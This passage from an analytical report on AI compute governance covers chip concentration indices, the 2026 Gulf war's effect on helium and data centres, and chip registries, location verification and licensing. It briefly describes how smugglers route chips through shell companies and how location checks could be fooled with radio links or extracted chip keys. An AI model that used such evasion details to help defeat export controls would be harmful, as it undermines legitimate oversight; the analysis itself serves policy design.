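| World capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 | 22% | 5% |
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5 | 20% | 4% |

The figure for agents is higher because it accounts for memory and communication between chips, where new hardware has improved more than one would infer from a count of operations. All these rates could change. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though these are not statistically significant. If growth slowed to twofold a year, the holder would keep half its share after one year and a quarter after two.

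A falling share of computing power matters to a company or state that wants systems nobody else can match, but much less for a task that needs a fixed amount of computing. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at once. Two years after its last delivery, the laboratory would still have that capacity, apart from chips that had broken down, and that may be all a ruler needs to monitor a population.

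The world's stock of chips is growing so fast that a register of new sales started now would soon cover most of it, even if nobody traced the old chips. At a growth factor of 2.6 a year, chips sold from now on will make up 62% of the stock in one year and 85% in two.

Public estimates are much too rough to replace such a register. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on company reports, analysts and the press, and most of its ranges run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. The world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. A tenth of that would fill a data centre as large as Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known in November.

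### Copied weights and rented chips

A leaked file of model weights can supply everyone who wants it, because each recipient can make more copies. A coal ship that slips through a blockade delivers only one cargo, which can be burned only once. A restriction on chips that lets a few shipments through still keeps most chips from the people it targets, but a restriction on weights fails after one leak. Copying also leaves the original file in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

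Running a leaked model still takes chips, so a monitor can continue to watch the hardware. The model also becomes outdated as developers release better ones. Even without a leak, secrecy may not preserve an advantage for long. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models, which anyone may download, six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. If that gap persists, a model with comparable cyber capabilities will be freely available about half a year after a developer releases a closed one.

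Chips are hard to copy, but people can use them from another country. Someone who wanted to burn coal in Hamburg had to bring it there, whereas a developer can train a model on another continent by moving only data. According to Epoch AI's customs research, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022, and 10% in China. A monitor can use these figures to identify which government could regulate or seize the chips, but not who benefits from them.

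Ownership records don't show who uses AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent what they use, and Google's own AI laboratory can't use much of Google's compute because Google rents it out or needs it for other work, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains. The data centre Colossus 1 belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a competing developer, as its user.

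A monitor needs to know who rents AI chips, and that information is mostly in private contracts. But a cloud provider that rents out chips can see that a customer is still using its machines and can switch them off, whereas an oil exporter loses control of a cargo on delivery.

### Fewer people who can refuse

A miners' strike stopped the supply of fresh coal, but if everyone who makes AI chips went on strike, the chips already in data centres would keep running. Chipmaking still depends on many skilled people, including the engineers who service ASML's machines, so they have some leverage, but it works slowly and depends on whom they refuse. A single customer that lost its supply would fall behind at the rates calculated above, whereas a strike that halted all production would protect whoever was ahead, because everyone's share of the chips would stay the same.

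Data centres and developers also need workers, though far fewer than a coalfield did. Forethought assumes in its coup scenarios that AI could eventually replace most of the developers' researchers. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently been doubling about every month. This suggests that they are handing more work to the agents, but not that OpenAI could manage without the researchers.

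If a few dozen people supervised AI systems that did the work of thousands of researchers, an investigator would have fewer witnesses to question and would have to rely more on computer logs, which the company itself designs and keeps.

### Containers and low inventories

Container shipping spread from the 1950s and replaced loose cargo with standard steel boxes that cranes can move between ships, trains and lorries. Ports needed far fewer dockers, and dockers lost much of their power to stop trade. The new system also produced more data. Every container has a number and documents that declare its contents, and large ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS).

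Trade records often don't identify the final user. A freight forwarder may book the space on the ship, a distributor may buy the goods, and the recipient named on the documents may be a reseller. Customs officers open only a small fraction of the boxes. Comparing records from both ends of a route can reveal a problem but not who caused it. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

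Cheap and predictable transport also allowed manufacturers to keep smaller stocks. A factory with a few weeks' supply of a material has only those weeks to find another source, whereas the British government had piles of coal to draw on in 1984. A supplier that the factory could replace if it had a year therefore becomes a chokepoint. Small stocks do make monitoring easier, because orders follow actual use closely and an unusually large purchase stands out.

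AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and weigh little, so they can travel by air. Closing a strait therefore disrupts shipments of finished chips much less than shipments of coal or oil, though it can still delay the materials used to make the chips.

### The Gulf conflict of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran. Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against Gulf states that host American bases, and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz. The closure stopped cargoes including helium, which Qatar extracts from natural gas.

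Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and lithography machines, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive chemicals. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that no other gas can viably replace it in any of these roles. Qatar produced a third of the world's helium in 2025. Taiwan's chipmakers had become more dependent on Qatar shortly before the war. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) shows that nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports came from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. South Korea bought almost 65% of its helium from Qatar.

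Iranian attacks shut down Qatar's gas complex at Ras Laffan within days. Qatar said strikes in March had caused a lasting loss of 14% of its yearly helium exports and warned that repairs could take up to five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. Most of the immediate loss came from the shutdown and the blocked strait. Short-term prices more than doubled, and the American supplier Airgas told one customer to expect at most half the helium it usually needs each month. About 200 of the special containers that carry helium were also stuck in the strait, and Small (2026) notes in *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* that repositioning them could take months.

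The largest chipmakers, which could outbid most other buyers, seem to have coped with the helium shortage. Jacobs, in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*, reports that SK Hynix had enough in stock and that TSMC expected no significant short-term effect. The total computing power of the Google AI chips shipped by its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The shortage evidently didn't stop production of advanced chips, though this doesn't show how many more Broadcom would have shipped in peacetime.

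Asian chipmakers replaced Qatari helium mainly with helium from other countries. South Korea approached American producers in March, and by July Yu (2026), in *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US*, described a broader move from Qatari to American supply. China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July to protect its own users, which Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, reads as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage to last. The shortage was continuing in mid-October, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. The change in suppliers made Asian chipmakers less dependent on Qatar but more dependent on the United States, which already decides who may buy Nvidia's best chips.

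Shipping was slow to recover as well. A ceasefire began in April, and some of the first container ships returned to the Gulf in late June (The Maritime Executive, *Shipping Through Hormuz Holds Steady, But Little Clarity on Peace Talks*), but fighting resumed on 8 July. In mid-November, traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was still about 65% below its pre-war level. Oil exports were nevertheless recovering (Schuler 2026, *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*), so the number of ships was a poor guide to how much oil was leaving the Gulf.

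The count was also unreliable, because AIS shows only ships that transmit. On 15 June, tracking data showed no significant tanker crossings apart from one gas carrier. But ships had been moving oil along Oman's coast for weeks with US Navy support and their transponders off, according to MarineLink's *Global Shippers* (2026). In late November the navy recorded about 32 assisted crossings a day, compared with about 138 daily crossings of all kinds in 2025. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) cautions that even the combined military and commercial figures don't give a complete total. A tracking system that works well in peacetime can fail once ships have a reason to hide, and their escorts then hold the best remaining records.

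The war also damaged data centres directly. In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage, and banking apps in the region went down. AWS divides each cloud region into several availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres, so that customers can keep working if one fails. In April, a second Bahrain zone failed and that whole cloud region went offline. On 15 September, AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in only one of the three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

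These were ordinary cloud facilities. Data centres built for AI tend to be much larger, which makes them easier to bomb and also easier to monitor. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. Each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. OpenAI had agreed to take a fifth of a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, but by September it had not signed a lease, and Emirati officials were discussing underground data centres.

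Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that most of Amazon's customers in Bahrain had moved their work to other regions before April. The UAE, which usually has strict rules about keeping companies' data in the country, let some companies send it abroad. A map of working data centres would have shown Bahrain losing its whole AWS region in April, but not that most of the customers were still operating on machines in other countries, whose governments now had legal authority over them.

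## How to find the real chokepoints and measure them

Market shares alone are a poor guide to how much damage losing a supplier will do. Taiwan depended heavily on Qatar for rare gases, but its largest chipmakers seem to have coped with the loss of Qatari helium better than that dependence suggested.

A fuller procedure has six steps:

1. Draw the market around one step in the supply chain where buyers can't easily use something else.
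2. Find each supplier's share of that step.
3. Turn the shares into a measure of concentration.
4. Estimate how long a buyer would need to replace a lost supplier, and how long its stocks would last.
5. Identify which governments can legally order the supplier to refuse a customer or hand over records.
6. Check what an outsider can observe at that step.

An analyst can often do the first three steps from published figures. The fourth step shows whether a concentrated market is really a chokepoint, and the last two show who could use it and for what.

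### Drawing the market

According to the economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, five firms sell 70% of the equipment that chip factories use. But ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. A factory that can't get a lithography machine can't use etching equipment instead, however many firms sell it, so the analyst has to treat EUV machines as a separate market.

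An analyst can also define a market too narrowly, since every firm has a monopoly on its own brand. Akimitsu gives TSMC 90% of advanced packaging and labels the step CoWoS, TSMC's name for its own process. The figure therefore depends on whether rival processes could do the same job. Even ASML's position is open to some dispute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) mentions a claim that factories could make high-end chips without EUV machines, though much less efficiently.

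Akimitsu thinks the boundaries are already settled for steps like these because users have few or no ready substitutes. That is probably right for the next year or two, but over ten years it is an assumption, and governments are spending a lot of money to develop substitutes.

### From shares to an index

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which American competition agencies use when they review mergers. To calculate it, square each supplier's percentage share and add up the results:

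HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market split evenly between two firms scores 50² + 50² = 5,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, which is easier to picture.

TSMC's 90% share of advanced packaging adds 90² = 8,100 to the index. The other 10% would add 100 if a single competitor held it, but only 1 if a hundred firms split it equally. The index is therefore between 8,100 and 8,200, equivalent to about 1.2 equal firms. For the use of AI models, Akimitsu calculates an index of about 1,150, equivalent to 8.7 equal firms. He reports that American agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800, or fewer than about 5.6 equal firms.

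Published figures often give only the combined share of the largest firms, which is much less informative than their individual shares. Five firms make 90% of the world's silicon wafers. If they were equal in size, they would contribute 5 × 18² = 1,620 to the index, below the American threshold. If one of them had 70% and the others 5% each, they would contribute 5,000.

Squaring also magnifies disagreements between sources. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia at 83% of AI chip sales by value, and Akimitsu has one firm at 86%. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, published by SUERF, a European finance forum, gives Nvidia more than 90% of the hardware market. The corresponding minimum scores are about 6,900, 7,400 and 8,100. All three indicate extreme concentration, but someone who switched sources from one year to the next could report a rise of 1,200 points even if the market had not changed.

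The index also assumes that the firms are independent. If two firms with market shares *a* and *b* start acting as one, the index rises by 2*ab*. In high-bandwidth memory, the largest supplier has about 57%, and the index of 4,174 implies that the other two have roughly 22% and 21%. A merger of those two would add 2 × 22 × 21 = 924 points. A competition authority would be notified of a merger, but the OECD warns that AI companies can also extend their market power through partnerships too small to require notification. An analyst should check who owns stakes in each firm before relying on the market shares.

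Buyers' shares of capacity can also reveal chokepoints. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of the world's advanced processor, memory and packaging capacity the leading AI chip designers consume. A designer that has reserved most of the packaging capacity could hold back its competitors even if TSMC were willing to serve them.

### Why a cheap metal can stop production

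Gallium is a metal that some chips need. China produces about 99% of the world's raw gallium, so the index is 9,804. These chips need only tiny amounts, so China would barely affect chipmakers by raising the price.

Akimitsu explains why using the input's share of the product's cost. If a chip costs $10,000 to make and contains $1 worth of gallium (invented numbers), gallium's cost share is 0.01%. A 1% rise in the gallium price raises the chip's cost by 0.0001%, and even a tenfold rise adds only $9. But a manufacturer that can't get gallium can't make the chip at all, however much it would pay for the gallium. China's export restrictions have already made losing the supply a practical concern.

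A supplier can be fairly easy to replace even when the index is high. Gallium isn't mined on its own; refineries recover it while turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. They could recover it by adding equipment to existing plants, and a study that Akimitsu cites estimates that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current world production. Western companies don't do it because Chinese gallium is cheaper. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all gave up production for that reason, and a new producer would risk China cutting prices again.

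The same holds for several other minerals. China processes 93% of the world's graphite but has 32% of the reserves, and it refines 79% of the cobalt but has barely 1% of the reserves. Reserves were less concentrated than mining in all five minerals for which Akimitsu could compare them. Supply could therefore become less concentrated, given time to build refineries elsewhere. However, a new mine often takes a decade or more from discovery to first production, and EUV lithography took several decades to develop.

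No single supplier dominates electricity, and Akimitsu doesn't give it an index. Yet a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. Ranking the steps in the supply chain by concentration would therefore miss electricity, even though it may decide who can build the next data centre.

A chokepoint matters to the extent that finding a replacement takes longer than stocks will last. If a chip designer loses its memory supplier, has enough memory for six months and needs two years to find another supplier, it will go eighteen months without making chips. If world AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a developer that depended entirely on those chips would end that period with about 24% of its former share of world compute.

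### Concentration from minerals to models

Akimitsu calculated the index for steps all along the supply chain, using figures available in July 2026. He squared only the shares of named suppliers, so most of his results are minimums.

| Step | Largest share | Index | Equal suppliers | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19%, one developer | 1,149 | 8.7 | Traffic on OpenRouter |
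| Cloud services | 63%, three firms | 1,410 | 7.1 | Synergy Research Group |
| Chip design software | 74%, three firms | 2,030 | 4.9 | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57%, one firm | 4,174 | 2.4 | Counterpoint Research |
| Cobalt refining | 79%, China | 6,241 | 1.6 | Cobalt Institute |
| Advanced packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 | TrendForce |
| Rare-earth processing | 90%, China | 8,100 | 1.2 | International Energy Agency |
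| Graphite processing | 93%, China | 8,649 | 1.2 | Benchmark Mineral Intelligence |
| Raw gallium | 99%, China | 9,804 | 1.0 | US Geological Survey |
| EUV lithography | 100%, ASML | 10,000 | 1.0 | ASML is the only supplier |

His main conclusion is that concentration is modest among models and cloud providers, where regulators pay most attention, and severe among chips and minerals. The sources vary in quality, and he labels them accordingly. The gallium figure comes from an official government count, while the cobalt shares are an industry body's estimates. The cloud figure uses companies' revenue as a stand-in for their installed computing power.

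The figure for models is the weakest. OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Its traffic doesn't include requests from people who use the ChatGPT app or buy access directly from OpenAI. Its customers are also probably the least dependent on any one supplier, because people sign up for such a service to switch easily between models.

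*Reframing AI Loss of Control* puts the combined share of business use held by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 88%. Even if the three split that share equally, the index would be about 2,580, more than twice Akimitsu's figure and well above the American threshold. The two sources also point to different leading countries. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026 and American developers 33%, whereas all three companies in the business estimate are American.

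Akimitsu acknowledges that OpenRouter is only a proxy, and his broader conclusion would still hold at a score of 2,580 because packaging and lithography are far more concentrated. His claim that the model market is competitive is much less well supported.

### Counting by country

Another reason to be careful with the table is that it measures concentration among firms for models and chips but among countries for minerals. If several Chinese refiners compete to sell gallium, a firm-level index would be much lower. Part of the steep rise in concentration toward raw materials comes from this change of unit.

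A buyer worried about prices wants to know how many firms compete. For the fifth step, legal authority, the analyst should instead group the firms by the government that can give them orders.

Akimitsu measures the concentration of frontier models by both developer and country, using Epoch AI's records of which organisations released them. By developer, the concentration index was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to about twenty developers with equal shares. By country, he gives 5,539 for 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023. The 2026 figure is almost exactly as concentrated as cobalt mining, where the Democratic Republic of the Congo produces 73% of world output.

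The 2026 country-level figure covers only 23 models released by July, and comparing it with a firm-level figure for 2025 exaggerates the difference between countries and firms. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample (48%) and American ones released 68 (41%), which gives a country-level index of about 4,040. Releases were still much more concentrated by country than by firm, since that index is equivalent to about two and a half countries with equal shares, compared with twenty equal developers.

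Both figures count releases, so a model that hardly anyone uses has the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users. A company that released ten minor models would look ten times as important as a competitor that released a single excellent model.

A developer's nationality doesn't always show which government has leverage. China could order a Chinese company to stop releasing models, but it couldn't withdraw weights that people had already downloaded. If an American cloud provider runs a Chinese model for a customer in Brazil, the United States has more power to interrupt the service than China does. With hardware, more than one government can have leverage over the same company. The Dutch and American governments both have a say in what ASML sells.

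### Counting links between companies

Market shares don't show who depends on whom. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to work this out from public documents. They started with 36 model providers, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Nvidia, and searched Google for news of each one's partnerships, deals and investments, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract pairs of organisations from each page, along with the kind of relationship and who supplied whom.

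The network had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links after different names for the same organisation were combined and rarely mentioned organisations were removed. Each link represents one kind of relationship between two organisations in one month, so a partnership reported in the news in ten different months counts ten times.

They calculated several measures of concentration from the established links between companies. One is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every company has the same number of links and close to 1 when a few have nearly all of them. The table below gives their index on the same 10,000-point scale as above.

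| Kind of link | Companies | Gini | Share of the top tenth | Index | Equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80% | 200 | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 73% | 120 | 83 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79% | 250 | 40 |
| AI computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 86% | 540 | 18 |
| AI data | 559 | 0.764 | 71% | 260 | 38 |
| AI models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 85% | 360 | 28 |

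The index of 540 for hardware and Akimitsu's figures of 8,100 for packaging and 10,000 for lithography measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Akimitsu squares market shares, while Cen and colleagues square shares of documented relationships. Their count gives a contract under which TSMC packages millions of chips for Nvidia the same weight as a pilot project between two start-ups, if each appears in the news for one month. They say that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. Comparisons within their own table are more meaningful, and hardware is again the most concentrated area there.

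They also conclude that concentration is rising over time, but their figures support this only in part. The Gini coefficient has gone up, but so has the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration index, which normally means that concentration is falling. Both can rise when many small companies enter a market. If two firms each have half of a market, the Gini coefficient is 0. If 98 firms with almost no business join them, it rises to 0.98, although the original two are as dominant as before. A growing number of small start-ups could have raised the Gini coefficient for the map in the same way.

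Google has the most connections in the network (1,345), followed by Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). But OpenAI comes first when connections to well-connected organisations count for more, and Nvidia comes first when the count includes every organisation within two steps downstream. Cen and colleagues also looked for clusters of organisations that deal mostly with one another, and for companies that connect different clusters. In hardware, Nvidia has the most of these bridging connections (165), followed by AMD (48).

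These rankings partly reflect how the researchers searched, since all fifteen of the best-connected organisations were among the 36 they searched for by name. The best-connected companies are also not always the hardest to replace. ASML, which has few customers, is not in the top fifteen, though nobody could make the most advanced chips at today's cost without it. TSMC is also missing, though it comes first when the researchers rank companies by how far upstream they are.

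To check accuracy, the researchers compared 50 randomly chosen relationships with the original pages. They found 45 fully correct and one wrong, an investment that had already happened but was listed as a proposal. The pages for the other four could no longer be checked. One error in 46 is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could be slightly above 10%. They did not check the direction of each link, which the upstream ranking depends on.

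A more serious limit is that checking the links on the map can't reveal how many are missing. Cen (2025) said in *AI Supply Chains*, a talk about the project, that confidentiality clauses hide much of what companies agree to, and that a firm may describe the same deal differently in a press release and in a filing to the US securities regulator. The missing deals probably include many rentals of AI chips. About 80% of the links each rest on a single document. When several documents cover the same deal, they can disagree. In February 2026, for example, reports of Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI ranged from about $20 billion to as much as $100 billion.

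The map is still useful for tracing ownership and money. For example, it shows that Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, which helped found the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI has promised to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. An HHI calculation would treat these companies as independent. An analyst who finds such a chain can recalculate the index as if some of the firms acted together, which gives an upper limit for it.

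### What outsiders can observe

The sixth step asks whether anyone could see concentration building up, and whether there is anything at that step to restrict. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it has four properties:

- It is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in large data centres that draw a great deal of power. An estimate they cite found only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023.
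- It is excludable. Whoever has the chips can disconnect a user, and two users can't have the same computing power at the same time. By contrast, the US government failed in the 1970s to restrict an encryption method called RSA, because nobody can recall a published idea.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each one performs per second.
- Its supply is concentrated, so a regulator has to deal with only a few companies.

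They rate compute high on all four and rate data, algorithms, skilled people and trained models lower on most of them. The table below uses their ratings for compute, trained models and data. Rows with an asterisk extend the scheme to two steps they did not rate separately.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | High | High | High | High |
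| Data centres* | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Model weights | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Distribution to users* | Medium | Medium | Medium | High for app stores, lower for apps |

Outsiders can see a large data centre and estimate its capacity from its power supply, but only the operator's records show how much each customer uses. Distribution is also partly visible. Anyone can look up how popular an app is, but not what people ask it. Apple or Google can remove an app from its store, though users may still reach the service through a web browser.

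The ratings for chips hold for large clusters, but a few dozen chips fit in a van. Trade figures suggest that more than $3 billion worth were smuggled through Malaysia, so many can go untracked between the factory and the data centre. Rating chips and data centres separately makes this weakness easier to spot, because chips are easiest to count when they leave the factory and when they join thousands of others.

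The high rating for the concentration of trained models dates from February 2024, when Sastry and colleagues counted only tens of organisations at the frontier of AI development. It is hard to reconcile with Akimitsu's index of 490. The difference may come from how each defines the market. A sample with 164 frontier models in one year must include many well behind the best. An analyst worried about exclusive access to the strongest model should count only the developers that could match it.

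The medium rating for excludability also combines two different situations, because a developer can keep others from using its weights only if it hasn't published them.

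## Monitoring and restricting chips

A monitor who counts AI chips at the few companies that make them still has to follow the chips after they are sold. A chip may be resold several times, and even the company that designed it can lose track of it.

### What manufacturers know and what they can refuse

ASML knows how many of its lithography machines each factory has, and its engineers visit regularly to keep them running. The number of machines limits how many wafers a factory can process, so a factory can't expand if ASML stops selling it new ones. If ASML also withholds spare parts and repairs, output gradually falls. The Match Act, a bill in the US Congress, would press allied governments to cut off more of this trade with China. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that lawmakers have softened the bill so that companies like ASML could still service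 restricted machines with American permission.

A standard silicon wafer is 300 millimetres across and has room for roughly 60 processors the size of Nvidia's H100. A factory that starts 10,000 wafers a month could therefore make 7.2 million such processors a year if every one worked. If 80% work, it makes about 5.8 million, and if 30% work, about 2.2 million. This percentage is called the yield, and factory owners usually keep it secret, so an outsider who has counted the machines can calculate only the factory's maximum output.

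TSMC also receives the designs of the chips it makes, but it can't tell from a design who will use the chip. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The design matched an order from Sophgo, another Chinese company. TSMC had known exactly how many chips it was making, but not where they were going. It stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei.

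Each H100 needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a million stacks are enough for at most 200,000 chips. The United States has restricted sales of this memory to China since December 2024, and a Chinese designer with plenty of processors may now lack the memory to finish its chips.

The packaging company can count finished chips directly, and an inspector could compare its records with those of the other suppliers. Suppose a designer received a million working processors and five million memory stacks, but the packaging company reported only 900,000 chips. The inspector would know to ask about the other 100,000 processors, which might be faulty, in storage or at an undeclared packaging plant.

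Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers, which sell them to cloud providers and resellers. When senators asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, how the chips had ended up in China, he pointed to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

### Registering and inspecting chips

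Sastry, Heim and colleagues discuss a registry that would track AI chips from the factory onward. The maker would give each chip an ID that is hard to alter, and would report the first buyer. Each later seller would report the next buyer and remain responsible for the chip until they did. Owners would also report chips they scrap.

The first entries could be nearly complete because there are so few manufacturers, but later entries depend on resellers, who may lie. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes the usual method of smuggling. A shell company or distributor imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company disappears before anyone asks about the chips.

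Inspectors can test the registry without looking at every chip. If a company has diverted 10% of its chips, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one that is missing (1 − 0.9³⁰). If it has diverted only 1%, the same sample has a 26% chance, and inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to reach 95%. Inspectors have to choose the sample themselves, since a company that chooses which chips to show can show only the ones it still has. They also need to verify each chip's identity electronically, because a rack of dummy servers can look like a real one.

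### Locating a chip by how fast it answers

Visiting hundreds of data centres is slow and expensive. Modern AI chips allow a cheaper check because they can hold a secret key that proves their identity. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. The server then checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

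Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

distance = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 km of the server, but the chip could be much closer. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment delays messages, and the chip needs time to sign its reply, so even a chip in the next building might take 10 milliseconds. The owner can also add delay, but cannot make light travel faster. The test can therefore rule out distant locations when the reply is quick, but a slow reply proves very little.

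Whether 1,000 km is precise enough depends on how far the server is from the country to be ruled out. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Kuala Lumpur, is about 1,900 km away, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in 10 milliseconds cannot be in China. A chip that answers a server in Hanoi in the same time could be in China, because the border is less than 200 km away. A second server can help, since the chip must be within range of both. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to a round trip of a third of a millisecond.

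The calculation assumes ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so someone determined to cheat could use a radio link and be up to 1,500 km away. A thief who extracted a chip's key could also have a small computer in Malaysia respond in place of a chip in China, and the server would then locate the computer instead of the chip. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The check is most useful with a registry that shows which chips should have responded and whom to visit when they don't.

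Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because its signals don't easily penetrate data-centre walls and are easy to fake. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that a worldwide system for locating chips by signal delay would need 100 to 500 servers, each costing roughly $25,000 a year. The total, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, is less than the price of a thousand chips at the upper end of Nvidia's range.

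### Chips that need permission to run

Some proposals would build restrictions into the chip itself. A chip could require a signed licence and stop working properly when the licence expired, for example after a few weeks or a fixed amount of computing. Its owner could enter the licence by hand, so this would work even in a data centre without an internet connection. A diverted chip would stop being useful once its owner could no longer renew the licence.

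Sastry and colleagues also discuss limiting the fast connections between chips. A few dozen chips could then work together to run models, but their owner would find it very hard to combine thousands for a large training run. This is likely to get easier as developers learn to train over slower connections, and a manufacturer can't easily change the limit on chips it has already sold.

Licensing gives whoever signs the licences a new chokepoint, which they could use against an opposition newspaper or a foreign hospital. One remedy is to split the signing key among, say, five organisations and require three of them to approve any restriction. This protects against abuse by a single organisation, but three acting together could still abuse the power, as could an attacker who stole enough shares of the key.

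Nvidia opposes remote disabling. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025, Nvidia announced that they contained no kill switches or backdoors, which it believes would give hackers an opening. Transformer points out that location checks need neither. The chip only has to answer a message from a server, and the server can't use that answer to turn the chip off.

### How much smuggling there is

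Researchers cannot count smuggled chips directly, so they estimate the number from indirect evidence. If each AI chip accounts for $40,000 of a server's price, the $3.2 billion gap that Epoch AI found between Chinese and Malaysian trade records represents about 80,000 chips. This method misses chips that smugglers declared as something else or never declared, and it may include ordinary servers that the two customs services recorded differently.

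Using sales contracts, company filings and interviews, the *Financial Times* found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. At the same assumed price, that is about 25,000 chips, or 100,000 a year if the pace had continued. Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. These figures are close enough to suggest that about 100,000 chips were smuggled a year, but some of the underlying evidence overlaps, and the true number could easily be two or three times higher.

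A hundred thousand chips would be less than 1% of the world's stock, but a large number for China. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and those were weaker than Nvidia's best. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and private analysts gave higher figures. Even so, smuggling was probably substantial compared with China's own production.

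Criminal cases provide firmer evidence but cover only some smugglers. In November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) reported that seventeen defendants in six investigations had been charged since President Trump's return to office with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors.

### The Megaspeed investigation

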